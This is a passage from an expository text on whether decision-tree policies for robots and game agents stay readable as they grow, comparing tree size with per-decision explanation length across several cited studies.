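The answer also depends on what a person wants to read. Each additional level can double the number of leaves, so a tree with 1,024 leaves may need only ten tests for any one decision. The trees that Wen and colleagues trained for their four robot tasks show how differently the two quantities grow:

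| Task | Tests in the whole tree | Concepts used | Tests per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits-Snacks | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Heat-Bread | 12.6 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Cola | 17.6 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Coffee | 55.4 | 14.0 | 5.8 |

From the first task to the last, the tree grows about sevenfold, but the explanation of a single decision less than doubles in length. The size of the whole tree matters for questions such as whether the robot could ever pour water without a funnel in place. A program can answer some of these questions, but a person has to think of them first. The reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong was visible in a single path, while a loop in which an agent repeats the same few actions involves several paths.

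The few size limits in the literature are based on researchers' impressions. Vos and Verwer suspected that a tree with 29 nodes was already too large to understand completely, and by that standard the Coffee tree is far too large. Paleja and colleagues write that it is unclear how a tree's depth and the number of features in its leaf formulas relate to its readability. They add that experts could still verify a tree that is too large for its users, and that people could still interpret parts of it. A manufacturer could reasonably fall back on this, but it would mean giving up on users understanding the policy.

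One reply to the objection is that large trees are often unnecessary. The cart-pole tree that Ringer and Tokic pruned needed only six leaves. Wen and colleagues found that trees with at most four tests per decision did well in most of their tasks. When they varied the permitted depth between four and ten, four was always enough for the best result in Fruits-Snacks, and Heat-Bread never needed more than five. But in Coffee, the hardest task, the best tree always had a permitted depth of ten, the largest they tried. Small trees are therefore enough for easy tasks, but the task where a person would most need help understanding the robot called for the largest tree.

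A smaller tree isn't always easier to read. Ringer and Tokic point out that a larger tree may seem more readable if its attributes are easier to understand. A tree with 20 tests on concepts like "door open" could well be clearer than one with five tests on unnamed features. Paleja and colleagues also warn that users may not understand a continuous output, such as a steering angle, even when the path to it is short.

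Even so, most technical papers on tree policies infer readability from size or assume it. Ringer and Tokic count leaves and call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding. Wen and colleagues count concepts and tests. iTRACE uses reward as a stand-in for readability. Size is easy to measure and to compare between papers. But the Pong tree would have had the same number of leaves whether its tests named the ball or the opponent's paddle, and those names allowed someone to notice that the agent was watching the wrong object.
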